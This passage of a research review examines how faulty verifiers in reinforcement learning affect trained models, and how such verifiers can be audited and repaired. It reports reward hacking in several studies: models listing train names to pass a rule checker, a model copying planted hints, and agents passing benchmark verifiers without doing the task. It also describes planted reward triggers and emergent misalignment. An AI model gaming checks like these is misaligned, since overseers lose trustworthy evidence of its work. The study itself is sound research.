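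Omissions are also common in older answer keys. Chen and colleagues cite research that found the reference answers in question-answering benchmarks to be systematically incomplete. The production corpus has no human-written keys for the same questions, so it cannot show whether people would have left out fewer answers.

### Comparing people with models

The audits found many of the same kinds of mistake in established benchmarks' verifiers as in verifiers written by models. One such mistake is to require a detail of one particular solution. The developers' tests for the diagram tool required a function name that the task never mentioned, and one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's specifications in CodeSpecBench required a particular value for an internal setting.

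These audits do not show whether people or models make such mistakes more often. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 79% of the test suites that Qwen2.5-14B wrote in one HumanEval+ experiment rejected the reference solution, but the two rates are not directly comparable. The SWE-bench tests had to pass the reference solution to enter the benchmark, and three people then reviewed each task. Aggarwal and Hu also applied a stricter standard, counting a task if its tests would reject even one reasonable fix.

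The conditions differ in other ways too. The developers whose tests SWE-bench uses knew their own fix when they wrote them, and had no reason to allow for other people's solutions. They might have written fairer tests if asked. The Qwen model saw only a description and could not run code.

In a fair comparison, engineers and models would get the same task descriptions, tools and time, and neither would see the reference solution. Their verifiers would then check the same solutions, labelled by people who had written none of the verifiers. None of these audits did this. VerifierBench has suitable tasks and solutions, but its labels are not independent enough, because they match the verdicts of the source benchmarks' own verifiers.

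## Training experiments with faulty verifiers

Finding out how a verifier's wrong verdicts affect a model requires training one, since an audit can only show that the verdicts are wrong. Researchers have done this in two ways. Some train on verifiers that already contain mistakes, such as an answer key that a model wrote or the test suite of a popular benchmark. Others plant a mistake in an otherwise correct verifier. This gives cleaner measurements because they know exactly which rewards are wrong, but they also decide how easy the mistake is to exploit, so the results are weak evidence about how often training goes wrong in practice.

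### The noise model and its correction

The noise model that Cai and colleagues use treats a verifier's errors as random. Call its two error rates a for false acceptances and b for false rejections. An invalid solution, with a true reward of 0, then earns a on average, and a valid one, with a true reward of 1, earns 1 − b. One formula covers both cases:

expected observed reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

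The HumanEval+ test suites that Qwen2.5-72B wrote in a single pass had a = 0.034 and b = 0.578. The slope of the formula, 1 − a − b, is 0.388, which is the suites' normalised balanced accuracy. Random noise weakens the training signal but reverses it only if the slope is negative.

Cai and colleagues derive two corrections. The backward correction solves the formula for the true reward:

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

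For the 72B model's suites, a pass would earn a reward of 2.49 and a fail −0.09. A valid solution would then earn 1 on average and an invalid one 0, as under a correct verifier. However, individual rewards vary more, and the variation grows as the slope approaches zero. A developer also has to know both error rates to calculate these rewards.

The forward correction needs only the false rejection rate, b. It multiplies the update for each accepted solution by b and the update for each rejected one by b − 1, here 0.578 and −0.422. The weights average zero for valid solutions, because 42.2% of them are accepted and 57.8% are rejected, and −0.388 for invalid ones. The update therefore lowers the probability of invalid solutions, and valid ones gain the probability that the invalid ones lose.

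The backward correction shifts and rescales the rewards, and GRPO's usual normalisation removes any shift or rescaling. Applying the correction before normalisation would therefore leave the advantages unchanged, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected values directly in the update.

In tests on small mathematics models, with random errors planted in training at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, runs using either correction came close to the results of training without errors.

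### Why model-written test suites do not fit the noise model

In the noise model, every correct solution has the same chance of being rejected, but most model-written test suites accept either nearly all of the correct solutions to a problem or nearly none. The 72B model's false rejection rate of 58% comes mostly from problems on which every correct solution is rejected. On those problems the slope is close to 0, and on the others it is much higher than 0.388.

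Reweighting the verdicts cannot recover a signal from a test suite that rejects every solution. The forward correction would give every solution the same weight, −0.422, which on average favours none of them.

Cai and colleagues tested errors that repeat, using a hash of the answer's text to determine each error so that the same text always got the same verdict. They set the false rejection rate at 5% for answers in the expected format and 45% for answers in riskier formats, such as decimals. The false acceptance rate was 20% for both. Training without correction lowered the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

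Repetition alone therefore does not make the corrections fail. In this test, though, changing one word of an answer produced a new hash and a new chance of passing, so most questions still had correct answers that earned a reward. By contrast, if a test suite contains a wrong expected output, a correct program will fail however it is worded or structured.

### A group of eight samples

The effect of an error on an update also depends on the other samples in the group. Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a problem. The table shows the GRPO advantage of each kind of solution in five situations.

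| Situation | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four are correct, and the verifier makes no mistakes | +1.00 | – | – | −1.00 |
| Four are correct, and the verifier rejects all eight | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| Four are correct, and the verifier accepts only one of them | +2.65 | −0.38 | – | −0.38 |
| Four are correct, and the verifier accepts them and one wrong solution | +0.77 | – | +0.77 | −1.29 |
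| None is correct, and the verifier accepts one | – | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |

If the verifier rejects all eight, the model learns nothing from the problem. If it accepts one of the four correct solutions, that solution gets a larger boost than it would from a correct verifier, because the standard deviation is small when few solutions pass. The other correct solutions get the same penalty as the wrong ones, as in the two-index example. The advantages of the four correct solutions still add up to +1.51, compared with +4 under a correct verifier.

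The effect on training depends on whether the verifier repeats the same error. If a random one of the four correct solutions passed in each round, all four would become more likely over many rounds. If the verifier always accepts the same one, each round makes that solution more likely and the other three less likely. The model would become more accurate as measured by a correct verifier, but its solutions would become less varied.

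The last row shows why false acceptances can be serious on hard problems. If the model produces no correct solutions, a single wrong solution that the verifier accepts gets the full +2.65, and nothing in the group counteracts it.

### Training on answer keys written by a model

Chen and colleagues tested model-written verifiers in training on two tasks. They had Qwen2.5-14B write an answer key for every question in a single pass, then trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO, once on the model-written keys and once on reference keys, with everything else the same. They ran six such pairs of runs for each task.

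In one task, the model must give a whole number that fits a description, such as a number between 20 and 80 that is divisible by 3 or by 5. A program computes every valid answer, so the reference key is complete. The model trained on 100 descriptions and was tested on 60 others. In the other task, the model must give a word with a given meaning. This task uses WordNet as the reference and has 2,040 questions for training and 360 for testing.

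| Task | Valid answers included in the model-written keys | Accuracy before training | After training on model-written keys | After training on reference keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 93% | 88.8% | 95.3% | 97.2% |
| Synonyms | 51% | 56.7% | 72.6% | 91.1% |

Models trained on the model-written keys scored 1.9 points lower on the numbers and 18.5 points lower on the synonyms than models trained on the reference keys. The reference keys did better in all six pairs on each task (p = 0.031). Even so, training on the model-written keys produced about three quarters of the possible gain on the numbers and almost half on the synonyms.

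The result for the numbers is more reliable, because the reference is complete and the test descriptions did not appear in training. The size of the loss is still uncertain, since it ranged from 0.1 to 3.2 points across the six pairs. In an earlier scoring with eight answers per question, the model-written keys appeared to do better by 0.8 points in one pair. That difference disappeared when Chen and colleagues scored the same models with 32 answers per question.

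For synonyms, WordNet supplied the reference key and also scored the results, so the models trained on its answers had an advantage. WordNet is incomplete, and some answers it doesn't list may be valid. The models trained on model-written keys could be better if more than about two thirds of their unlisted answers were valid and none of the unlisted answers from the models trained on WordNet were. If the same share were valid for both groups, the models trained on WordNet would stay ahead. Chen and colleagues have not had people check the unlisted answers.

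Neither task shows the effect of false rejections alone, because the model-written keys also contain wrong answers. The synonym keys left out 49% of the valid words, but the trained model mostly chose common words that the keys included, so only about 12% of its valid answers went unrewarded. However, 18% of its rewarded answers were wrong according to WordNet, and Chen and colleagues attribute most of the damage on this task to false acceptances.

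They had also predicted that training on the model-written keys would make the model stop giving valid answers that the keys left out and give less varied answers, much as in the group of eight. Neither prediction held. The share of valid answers missing from the keys was 11% before training and 12% after. Variety fell slightly, but less than it did with the reference keys. Training made only one pass through the data, so a longer run might have a different effect.

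Larger models had the same problem. Chen and colleagues repeated the synonym experiment with four other models, using the same keys and three pairs of runs for each model. The losses ranged from 23 to 32 points. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, fell from 74.0% before training to 70.1% after training on the model-written keys.

### Mathematics checkers that reject correct answers

Programs that compare mathematical answers provide a better test of false rejection, because they rarely accept wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, a study by Huang and colleagues found that at least 99% of the answers these programs accepted in mathematics were correct. On average, the programs accepted 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics, but only 35% to 58% in general science.

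Gupta and Joshi also describe a training experiment by Xu and colleagues. In an audit of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, 38.5% were correct. A model trained on the checker's verdicts scored 51.8, and one trained after the researchers corrected the false rejections scored 54.5. The false rejections slowed learning and lowered the final score, but by less than one might expect given how many there were.

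Cai and colleagues studied natural errors as well as planted ones. They used TinyV, a small language model that Xu and colleagues developed, to recheck some answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Checker, with rejected answers rechecked | Checker, with the forward correction |
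|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Rewarding the answers that TinyV approved lowered the average for three of the four models. A likely reason is that TinyV also approved some wrong answers, so rechecking replaced false rejections with false acceptances. When Cai and colleagues used TinyV only to estimate the false rejection rate and then applied the forward correction, accuracy was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the plain checker. A correction that assumes random noise can therefore help with a real checker, at least when many correct answers still pass.

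Replacing the checker with a language model can cause a more serious failure. In the study by Huang and colleagues, training on a rule-based checker led to lower final accuracy. Training on a language model that they had fine-tuned as a verifier went well until about step 450, when the reward and the true accuracy began to diverge because the model in training had found answers that fooled the verifier. This did not happen with a discriminative verifier, which produces a score without writing out its reasoning.

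### Test suites that accept wrong programs

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false acceptances that nobody had planted. The experiment used MBPP, which has about three tests per problem, and MBPP+, a later version that adds about 105 more. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the additional tests in another five. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the study, committing to the main analyses before collecting the data.

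The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points. But on new problems, the model trained on the additional tests scored only 0.2 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The upper bound of the estimate was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set as the largest negligible difference. Both models were scored with the additional tests, which should have favoured the model trained on them, so the absence of a clear advantage is more convincing.

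Many of the rewards counted as wrong may have been correct, which would partly explain why they did so little damage. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the additional ones, and confirmed that about 48% were faulty. Other failures reflected problems with the tests themselves. The comparison is therefore between two imperfect verifiers, one of which may reject some correct programs.

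The faulty programs also had little in common. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different, and none showed signs of deliberate cheating. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, and their share of the rewards did not grow during training, even in a run twice as long. Zhang concludes that the tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making and that it did not learn to exploit the tests.

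Zhang could predict before training which problems would lead to the most undeserved rewards. It sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the undeserved rewards during training, but it does not predict whether those rewards will harm the model. In exploratory analyses, the model improved less on new problems with weak original tests when it was trained on the original tests, but this pattern did not clearly appear in two other model families.

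The main result held in the other two model families. But all three models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang does not claim that it would hold for larger models or much longer training.

### A checker that tests labels instead of rules

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports a natural flaw that models do learn to exploit. Its tasks describe a set of trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model must state a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the rule to the given trains and tests whether it gives the correct labels.

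A model can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name, which doesn't explain why they are eastbound and would not work for a new train. The checker is missing a condition, like the sorting verifier that tests only whether the output is in order.

Helff and colleagues add the condition by renaming the trains and cars while keeping properties such as colour the same. A rule about red cars still gives the right labels after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the usual check but fails the check with the new names.

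The GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, produced shortcuts, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not, produced none. The models produced more shortcuts on harder tasks, with 458 in the ten hardest levels and 40 in the ten easiest. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

This comparison cannot show that the training caused the shortcuts, because the models differ in many other ways. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of the same base model with the Olmo 3 training pipeline, changing only the checker. With the usual checker, the reward diverged from the score on the renamed tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that the gap appeared at about step 250 and reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed close to zero.

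On MBPP, by contrast, undeserved rewards did not increase over 400 steps. One difference is that listing the trains works on every task, while a buggy program usually passes only the tests for one problem. The train result comes from one type of puzzle, so it does not show how many real verifiers have a flaw that can be exploited on every task.

### Planted errors, random and systematic

Experiments with planted errors support this explanation, because they can vary the pattern of errors while keeping the task the same. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes several, including one in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, so tolerance for random errors varies between models.

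Egashira and colleagues planted errors in the verifier that depended on the wording of an answer. When the word "python" triggered a false acceptance in arithmetic tasks, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When opening with "Certainly" was the trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause a similar drop, because the model did not learn to use it. The size of the drop depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model used it before training.

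It is less clear whether false acceptances or false rejections do more harm when errors are random. Rad and colleagues compared them on programming tasks at the same slope of 0.3. Their model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that false rejections did more harm on school mathematics problems.

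### When the reward rises and correctness falls

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when false acceptances make a model worse. Its theory assumes that the verifier accepts every correct response, so it doesn't cover false rejections, which are the more common error in model-written test suites. Let p be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then p × (1 − q).

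Training increases p, but q can increase as well. If p rises from 50% to 60% while q rises from 30% to 50%, the share of correct responses falls from 35% to 30% even though the reward has gone up.

The theory also gives a condition for q to grow. Call the average directions in which the model's parameters must move to make correct, wrongly accepted and rejected responses more likely s_G, s_H and s_N. The share of wrong responses among the accepted ones grows when

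(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The q term is never negative, and it is larger when wrong responses already receive a larger share of the rewards. This can produce a feedback loop in which common errors become more common. The other term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted responses over correct ones. If this term is negative and large enough to outweigh the q term, q shrinks.

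In a simple simulated task, reward and correctness both improved when q started at 10%. When q started at 30%, correctness improved at first and then fell. When q started at 50%, correctness fell throughout the recorded period.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and wrong digits before it. Copying the hint would therefore earn the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on example responses, of which 30% were correct and 30% were wrong but accepted by the verifier. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

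This shows how complete the failure can be, but the conditions made it unusually likely. The shortcut appeared in every prompt and always worked, and the model already used it often.

Moya and colleagues also prove that nobody can detect such errors from the training record alone, however long training lasts. The record contains prompts, responses and verdicts, and it would be identical if every accepted response were correct. Detecting the errors requires independent information about which responses are correct.

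The researchers audited accepted responses and used the resulting correctness labels to adjust the update against wrong responses, without slowing the growth in acceptance. When they audited every accepted response, 97.2% of test responses were correct, compared with 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. The audits were always correct, which would be hard to achieve on a task where the verifier is difficult to write.

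### Seven ways to weaken a verifier

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared several planted verifier flaws on one task. The model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked an action by citing the features that determined the decision. The ten features, such as the user's role, have 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can check them all and compute exactly which features matter. The true reward is high when the model cites the relevant features and no others.

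The researchers weakened this exact verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each version. They also scored every response with the exact verifier. Before training, the model's average true reward was 0.731. The table shows four of the seven versions.

| What the verifier rewards | Chance of preferring the worse explanation | Reward the verifier reported at the end | True reward at the end |
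|---|---|---|---|
| Citing the relevant features and no others (exact) | 0% | same as true reward | 0.871 |
| Citing enough features to guarantee the decision | 21% | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Citing relevant features, with no penalty for others | 13% | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Naming the right decision, whatever the explanation | 50% | 1.000 | 0.714 |

When the verifier did not penalise irrelevant features, the model learned to pad its explanations with them. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The reward from the verifier rose while the explanations became worse than before training.

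The verifier that rewarded only the decision caused a different problem. The model almost always named the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the responses in a group earned the same reward. The model learned nothing from those steps, even though the reward looked perfect.

Some flaws did no clear harm. One verifier could not tell closely related features apart, and another used a language model to identify the features an explanation cited. Both still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones.

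Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues used explanations they had constructed to measure the chance that the verifier would prefer a worse explanation. This chance, whether the verifier scored too high or too low, and a short trial run together predicted the type of failure, but not reliably its size. Rewarding any sufficient set of features lowered the true reward in all ten replication runs, which used other settings and models, and the loss was statistically clear in seven. The size of the loss varied too much for a measurement from one setup to predict it in another.

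### Effects beyond the training task

Training on a faulty verifier can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Cai and colleagues, uncorrected verifier errors in mathematics training lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 73.9 to 43.9. A developer who tested the model only on mathematics would have missed most of the damage.

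Cheating is a more serious concern. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model that learns to exploit its rewards can become misaligned in situations unrelated to the original flaw. Zhang argues that undeserved rewards for honest mistakes don't involve the cheating thought to cause this effect. For example, a program with an ordinary bug may pass a weak test suite even though the model was trying to solve the problem. Zhang's experiment did not measure misalignment, so it is still untested whether years of accumulated gaps in ordinary test suites could have a similar effect.

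## Experiments in checking and repairing a verifier

Faulty verifiers would do less damage if developers could find and fix the faults before training. A model cannot reliably do this alone. The Qwen2.5 models, for example, failed to improve their own answer keys by filtering them. Researchers have therefore tested methods that use evidence the verifier's author did not have, such as a correct solution or a set of labelled outputs.

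### Discarding suites that reject a correct solution

The simplest method is to run each test suite once, on the problem's reference solution, and discard the suite if it rejects that solution. Chen and colleagues did this with the HumanEval+ suites, then measured the remaining suites on their pool of other solutions.

| Author of the suites | False rejections, all suites | False rejections, kept suites | Suites kept | Wrong solutions rejected by kept suites | Kept suites that accept everything |
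|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.9% | 4.3% | 34.8% | 82.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.4% | 5.1% | 20.1% | 91.4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 71.1% | 2.5% | 26.8% | 91.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8% | 1.4% | 39.0% | 91.9% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.9% | 0% | 13.4% | 85.7% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 0% | 4.9% | 54.2% | 25.0% |

The filter works because most suites either accept all correct solutions or reject them all, so one correct solution is usually enough to identify a bad suite. Using more solutions did not help. The 14B model's remaining suites had a false rejection rate of 1.3% after filtering with one solution from the pool and 2.4% after filtering with three.

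For the 72B model, the filter raised normalised balanced accuracy from 39 to about 90. The true negative rate fell from 96.6% to 91.9%, because many of the discarded test suites had rejected every solution, right or wrong.

Filtering out test suites that reject the reference solution does not catch suites that are too lenient, because a suite that accepts everything also accepts the reference solution. Only eight of Mistral-7B's 164 suites passed the filter, and two of those accepted every solution. Running each suite on a program known to be wrong would expose the ones that accept everything.

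The main drawback is that between 61% and 95% of tasks were lost. The remaining tasks are probably easier than average, because a model is more likely to write a correct test suite for an easy problem.

### Replacing wrong expected outputs

Discarding a suite also wastes its inputs, which are mostly good. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the wrong expected outputs with the reference solution's outputs and applied the filter again. They did not delete any assertions, because that would make a suite easier to pass.

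The earlier example about splitting parentheses into groups shows the repair. The faulty suite contained this assertion:

`assert candidate("(()())()") == ["(()())()"]`

The reference solution returns two groups, so the repaired assertion is:

`assert candidate("(()())()") == ["(()())", "()"]`

In the batch of 164 suites that Qwen2.5-14B wrote from a stricter prompt, the repair raised the number of usable suites from 34 (20.7%) to 113 (69.0%). The 113 suites rejected 94.6% of wrong solutions and had a false rejection rate of 3.6%, compared with 95.1% and 1.0% for the original 34. The false rejection rates exclude the reference solution.

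The gain was larger for models that were weaker at writing suites. The number of usable suites rose by a factor of 4.7 for Llama-3.2-3B, 6.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.6 for Mistral-7B, whose share of usable suites rose from about 4% to about 45%.

One result for Mistral-7B is hard to explain. Before the repair, 43% of the suites that passed the filter accepted everything, and the paper reports that none did afterwards. But the repair changes only assertions that the reference solution fails, and a suite that accepts everything has no such assertions. A developer who repairs suites should therefore still test them on a program known to be wrong.

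### Why invented exceptions survive

The repair cannot fix the other mistake in the parentheses suite, the invented ValueError for `(()`. That test calls the program and then reaches `assert False` unless the program has raised the error. The test has no expected output to replace, so the only fix is to remove it.

Chen and colleagues also disabled these 63 tests. The share of usable suites rose to 81.9%, and the suites still rejected 94.2% of wrong solutions. They treat this result as an upper limit on what repair could achieve, because they removed the tests instead of correcting them. About 18% of the suites still failed, so some must have had other faults.

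Replacing the invented error with whatever the reference solution returns for `(()` would wrongly fail any valid program that handles the input differently. Repairing ordinary assertions this way carries the same risk if the input is outside the description or the task allows several outputs. In the two-index task, the repair would record (0,3) as the only right answer, and the verifier would reject the other three valid pairs.

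### Solutions from other model families

Qwen models wrote all the solutions in the original pool, so Chen and colleagues built a second pool of 1,781 correct solutions from three other model families. The false rejection rate rose in every case they report:

| Suites | Qwen solutions | Solutions from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, filtered | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, repaired | 3.6% | 7.5% |
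| Llama-3.1-8B, repaired | 3.5% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7B, repaired | 5.9% | 16.1% |

Every solution in both pools passes the full HumanEval+ tests. Chen and colleagues conclude that the suites test incidental details of one implementation, and that the original rates were low partly because the Qwen suites were run on code in a similar style. Similar style cannot fully explain the low rates, since the rate rose even more for the Llama and Mistral suites.

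The rates are still far below the 58% to 95% for unfiltered suites. Chen and colleagues expect higher rates for solutions written by people, but they did not test this or train a model on the filtered or repaired suites.

### Choosing checks with labelled outputs

A developer who has examples of both correct and incorrect outputs can check whether a verifier wrongly rejects some outputs or wrongly accepts others. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) uses such examples to search for a small set of Python checks. By default, the set accepts an output only if it passes every check.

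A language model first writes up to three sets of checks. At each step, the search picks the set with the highest value of

F1 + α × exploration − β × number of checks + γ × feasibility.

The exploration term favours sets that the search has rarely tried to improve. Feasibility is 1 if the set correctly classifies more than half of the correct outputs and more than half of the incorrect ones, and 0 otherwise. The developer chooses the weights α, β and γ.

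A language model then reads the chosen set's code and some of its false acceptances and false rejections. It describes the loopholes and excessive restrictions, and another call to the model uses this description to write up to three revised sets. After 20 steps, the search returns the set with the best F1. In the experiments, that set had between one and six checks.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka labelled outputs from GPT-4.1 on four benchmarks: AIME (mathematics), LiveCodeBench (code), ComplexFuncBench (tool calls) and IFBench (following instructions). The table gives the F1 before and after the search for four of the five models that wrote checks.

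| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Haiku 4.5 | A verifier that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 38.8 → 80.1 | 56.6 → 73.8 | 46.7 → 62.5 | 38.8 → 73.1 | 38.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 47.4 → 79.6 | 43.7 → 56.8 | 38.6 → 64.0 | 37.8 → 37.8 | 37.9 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 30.1 → 85.1 | 27.7 → 62.4 | 55.6 → 96.4 | 27.7 → 54.0 | 27.7 |
| IFBench | 28.5 → 42.6 | 25.7 → 39.5 | 29.4 → 81.5 | 39.5 → 59.1 | 39.5 |

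The last column is calculated from GPT-4.1's accuracy on each benchmark, assuming that the reported F1 is the average of two scores, one for identifying correct outputs and one for identifying incorrect ones. The paper does not state this, but under this assumption eight of the 20 starting scores are within 0.1 points of what a verifier that rejects everything would score.

If that is right, many of the first attempts rejected everything, and the search could only improve them by getting them to accept some correct outputs, which reduced false rejections. But the 13.8-point gain for GPT-5.4 mini on IFBench is exactly what changing from a verifier that accepts everything to one that rejects everything would produce, and neither of those would give a model anything to learn from.

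The scores are probably too high, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tuned the weights for each task, reported the best run, and described no held-out questions. They did apply the finished checks to outputs from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks still scored between 58.8 and 79.5, but on ComplexFuncBench the search did not improve GPT-5.4's checks and lowered the score of GPT-5.4 mini's by 3.6 points.

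The method also has limits as a source of training rewards. The checks cannot run code, so on LiveCodeBench they have to predict whether a program is correct without executing it. Many test format or internal consistency, and a model in training could learn to pass these checks without giving correct answers. A language model extracts the values that the checks need, so the verifier is not fully deterministic.

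Pezeshkpour and Hruschka gave the checks to GPT-4.1 as tools for testing its drafts, rather than using them in training. This raised the model's accuracy by 17.0 points on IFBench and by 1.6 to 6.6 points on the other benchmarks.

### Comparing a verifier with a stricter one

Fuzzing tests software by running it on many unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to verifiers by altering answers, with some changes that should make them wrong and others that should not. The verifier being tested and a stricter, trusted one then check each answer. If only the stricter one rejects an answer, the other may have wrongly accepted it, and the developer can examine that case.

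In one test, Ray started with a faulty mathematics verifier that read the first number anywhere in a response. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marker before the final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing numbers more precisely reduced it to zero. Ray planted these faults and designed the stricter versions to remove them, so the result is weak evidence of how well fuzzing would work on an unfamiliar verifier.

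Ray also tested existing software on 100 mathematics answers, of which 40 were valid. Math-Verify accepted all 40 valid answers and 10 of the 60 invalid ones. A stricter verifier based on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, accepted all 40 valid answers and none of the invalid ones.

However, the SymPy version could read only 76% of the answers, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. All the unreadable answers in this test were invalid, but a valid answer in one of the same formats would also fail. The ten false acceptances are also debatable, because those answers gave the right value without the required marker and are wrong only if the marker is part of the task.

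Ray warns that excessive strictness can increase false rejections, but most of the fuzzing tests could not measure this because the tool-call tests and the main code tests contained no valid answers. In one tool-call test, a validator called jsonschema got a perfect score by accepting none of 80 invalid calls, but it could not parse any of them. A separate test had only four correct programs, and the strict verifier accepted all of them.

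### Finding flaws and patching them

Developers can also automate the search for flaws. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) use one agent to look for ways to pass a verifier without doing the task and another to patch each flaw the first one finds. A third agent then attempts the task honestly. If the third agent fails, the system undoes the patch.

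On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the patches reduced how often a stronger model passed without doing the task from 39.2% to 16.7%. But they also reduced the pass rate for honest attempts from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task about debugging a logistic regression, the patched verifier compared the program's gradients with a reference, so it rejected solutions that added regularisation, a common technique that changes those gradients.

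The honest attempt was meant to prevent this. However, one successful attempt shows only that the patched verifier accepts that particular solution.

The problem was much worse on KernelBench, a set of tasks that involve writing fast programs for graphics processors. To save time, Zhong and colleagues checked each patch with a fixed reference solution instead of an agent. Before the patches, the verifier passed 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions. The patches eventually stopped every attack in the evaluation, but in three of the four rounds reported without later corrections, the verifier also rejected every honest solution.

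The patches had blocked a standard way of loading custom code that the task's instructions use. The reference solution does not use it, so that solution kept passing. When Zhong and colleagues showed the patching agent some honest solutions that had failed, it relaxed the patches. The pass rate returned to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7. In the later rounds this did not let any attacks through, but the same changes to the patches from round five raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at cheating from 0% to 61%.

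One reference solution was therefore enough to identify most bad test suites on HumanEval+, but not to keep the KernelBench patches from becoming too strict. A likely reason is that correct HumanEval+ programs usually return the same outputs however they are written, while the KernelBench patches also restricted how a solution could work. Repeated patching makes this worse, because the system keeps any restriction that the reference solution happens to satisfy.

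### What each method needs from outside

None of these methods relies only on the verifier's author, and each leaves some errors undetected:

| Method | What the developer has to supply | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering suites | A correct solution | Suites that are too lenient, and restrictions that this solution satisfies |
| Replacing expected outputs | A correct program that runs on every test input | Missing tests, and outputs that are only one of several valid choices |
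| Searching with labelled outputs | Correct and incorrect outputs with reliable labels | Mistakes about kinds of output that are not in the labelled set |
| Fuzzing | A trusted, stricter verifier and answers whose correctness is known | Mistakes that both verifiers share |
| Finding and patching flaws | A reference solution or an agent that can do the task honestly | Flaws that the attacking agent misses, and valid approaches that nobody tries |

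Where this evidence is missing, people can help by labeling outputs, examining answers on which two verifiers disagree, or supplying unusual valid solutions. Such solutions would have exposed the blocked method on KernelBench.

The evidence should be independent of the author, because an author's own test solutions may share its mistakes, as some did on VerifierBench.

### If a reference solution exists, why write a verifier?

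A model-written verifier is largely unnecessary when a task has a reference solution and each input has only one correct output, which is one objection to filtering and repair. The developer can run the reference solution and compare results, as the contest pipelines do, and the model only has to choose the inputs. The repaired suites show that its choices are still useful.

The objection is weaker when a task has many valid answers. A developer can use a single known solution to test a checker that then scores many different solutions, even though that solution can't serve as the answer key. In the two-index task, suppose a model writes a checker that correctly tests the sum and whether the indices are distinct, but wrongly assumes that indices start at 1. The checker rejects the known solution (0,3), which exposes the mistake. Once the model corrects it, the checker accepts all four valid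 pairs, although the developer supplied only one.

One solution will not expose every mistake. If the checker required the smaller index to come first, (0,3) would pass, but (3,0) and (2,1) would fail. The developer could find this error by reversing the known answer. If the checker did not require distinct indices, the developer would need an invalid example to find the error, such as (1,1) with a target of 4.

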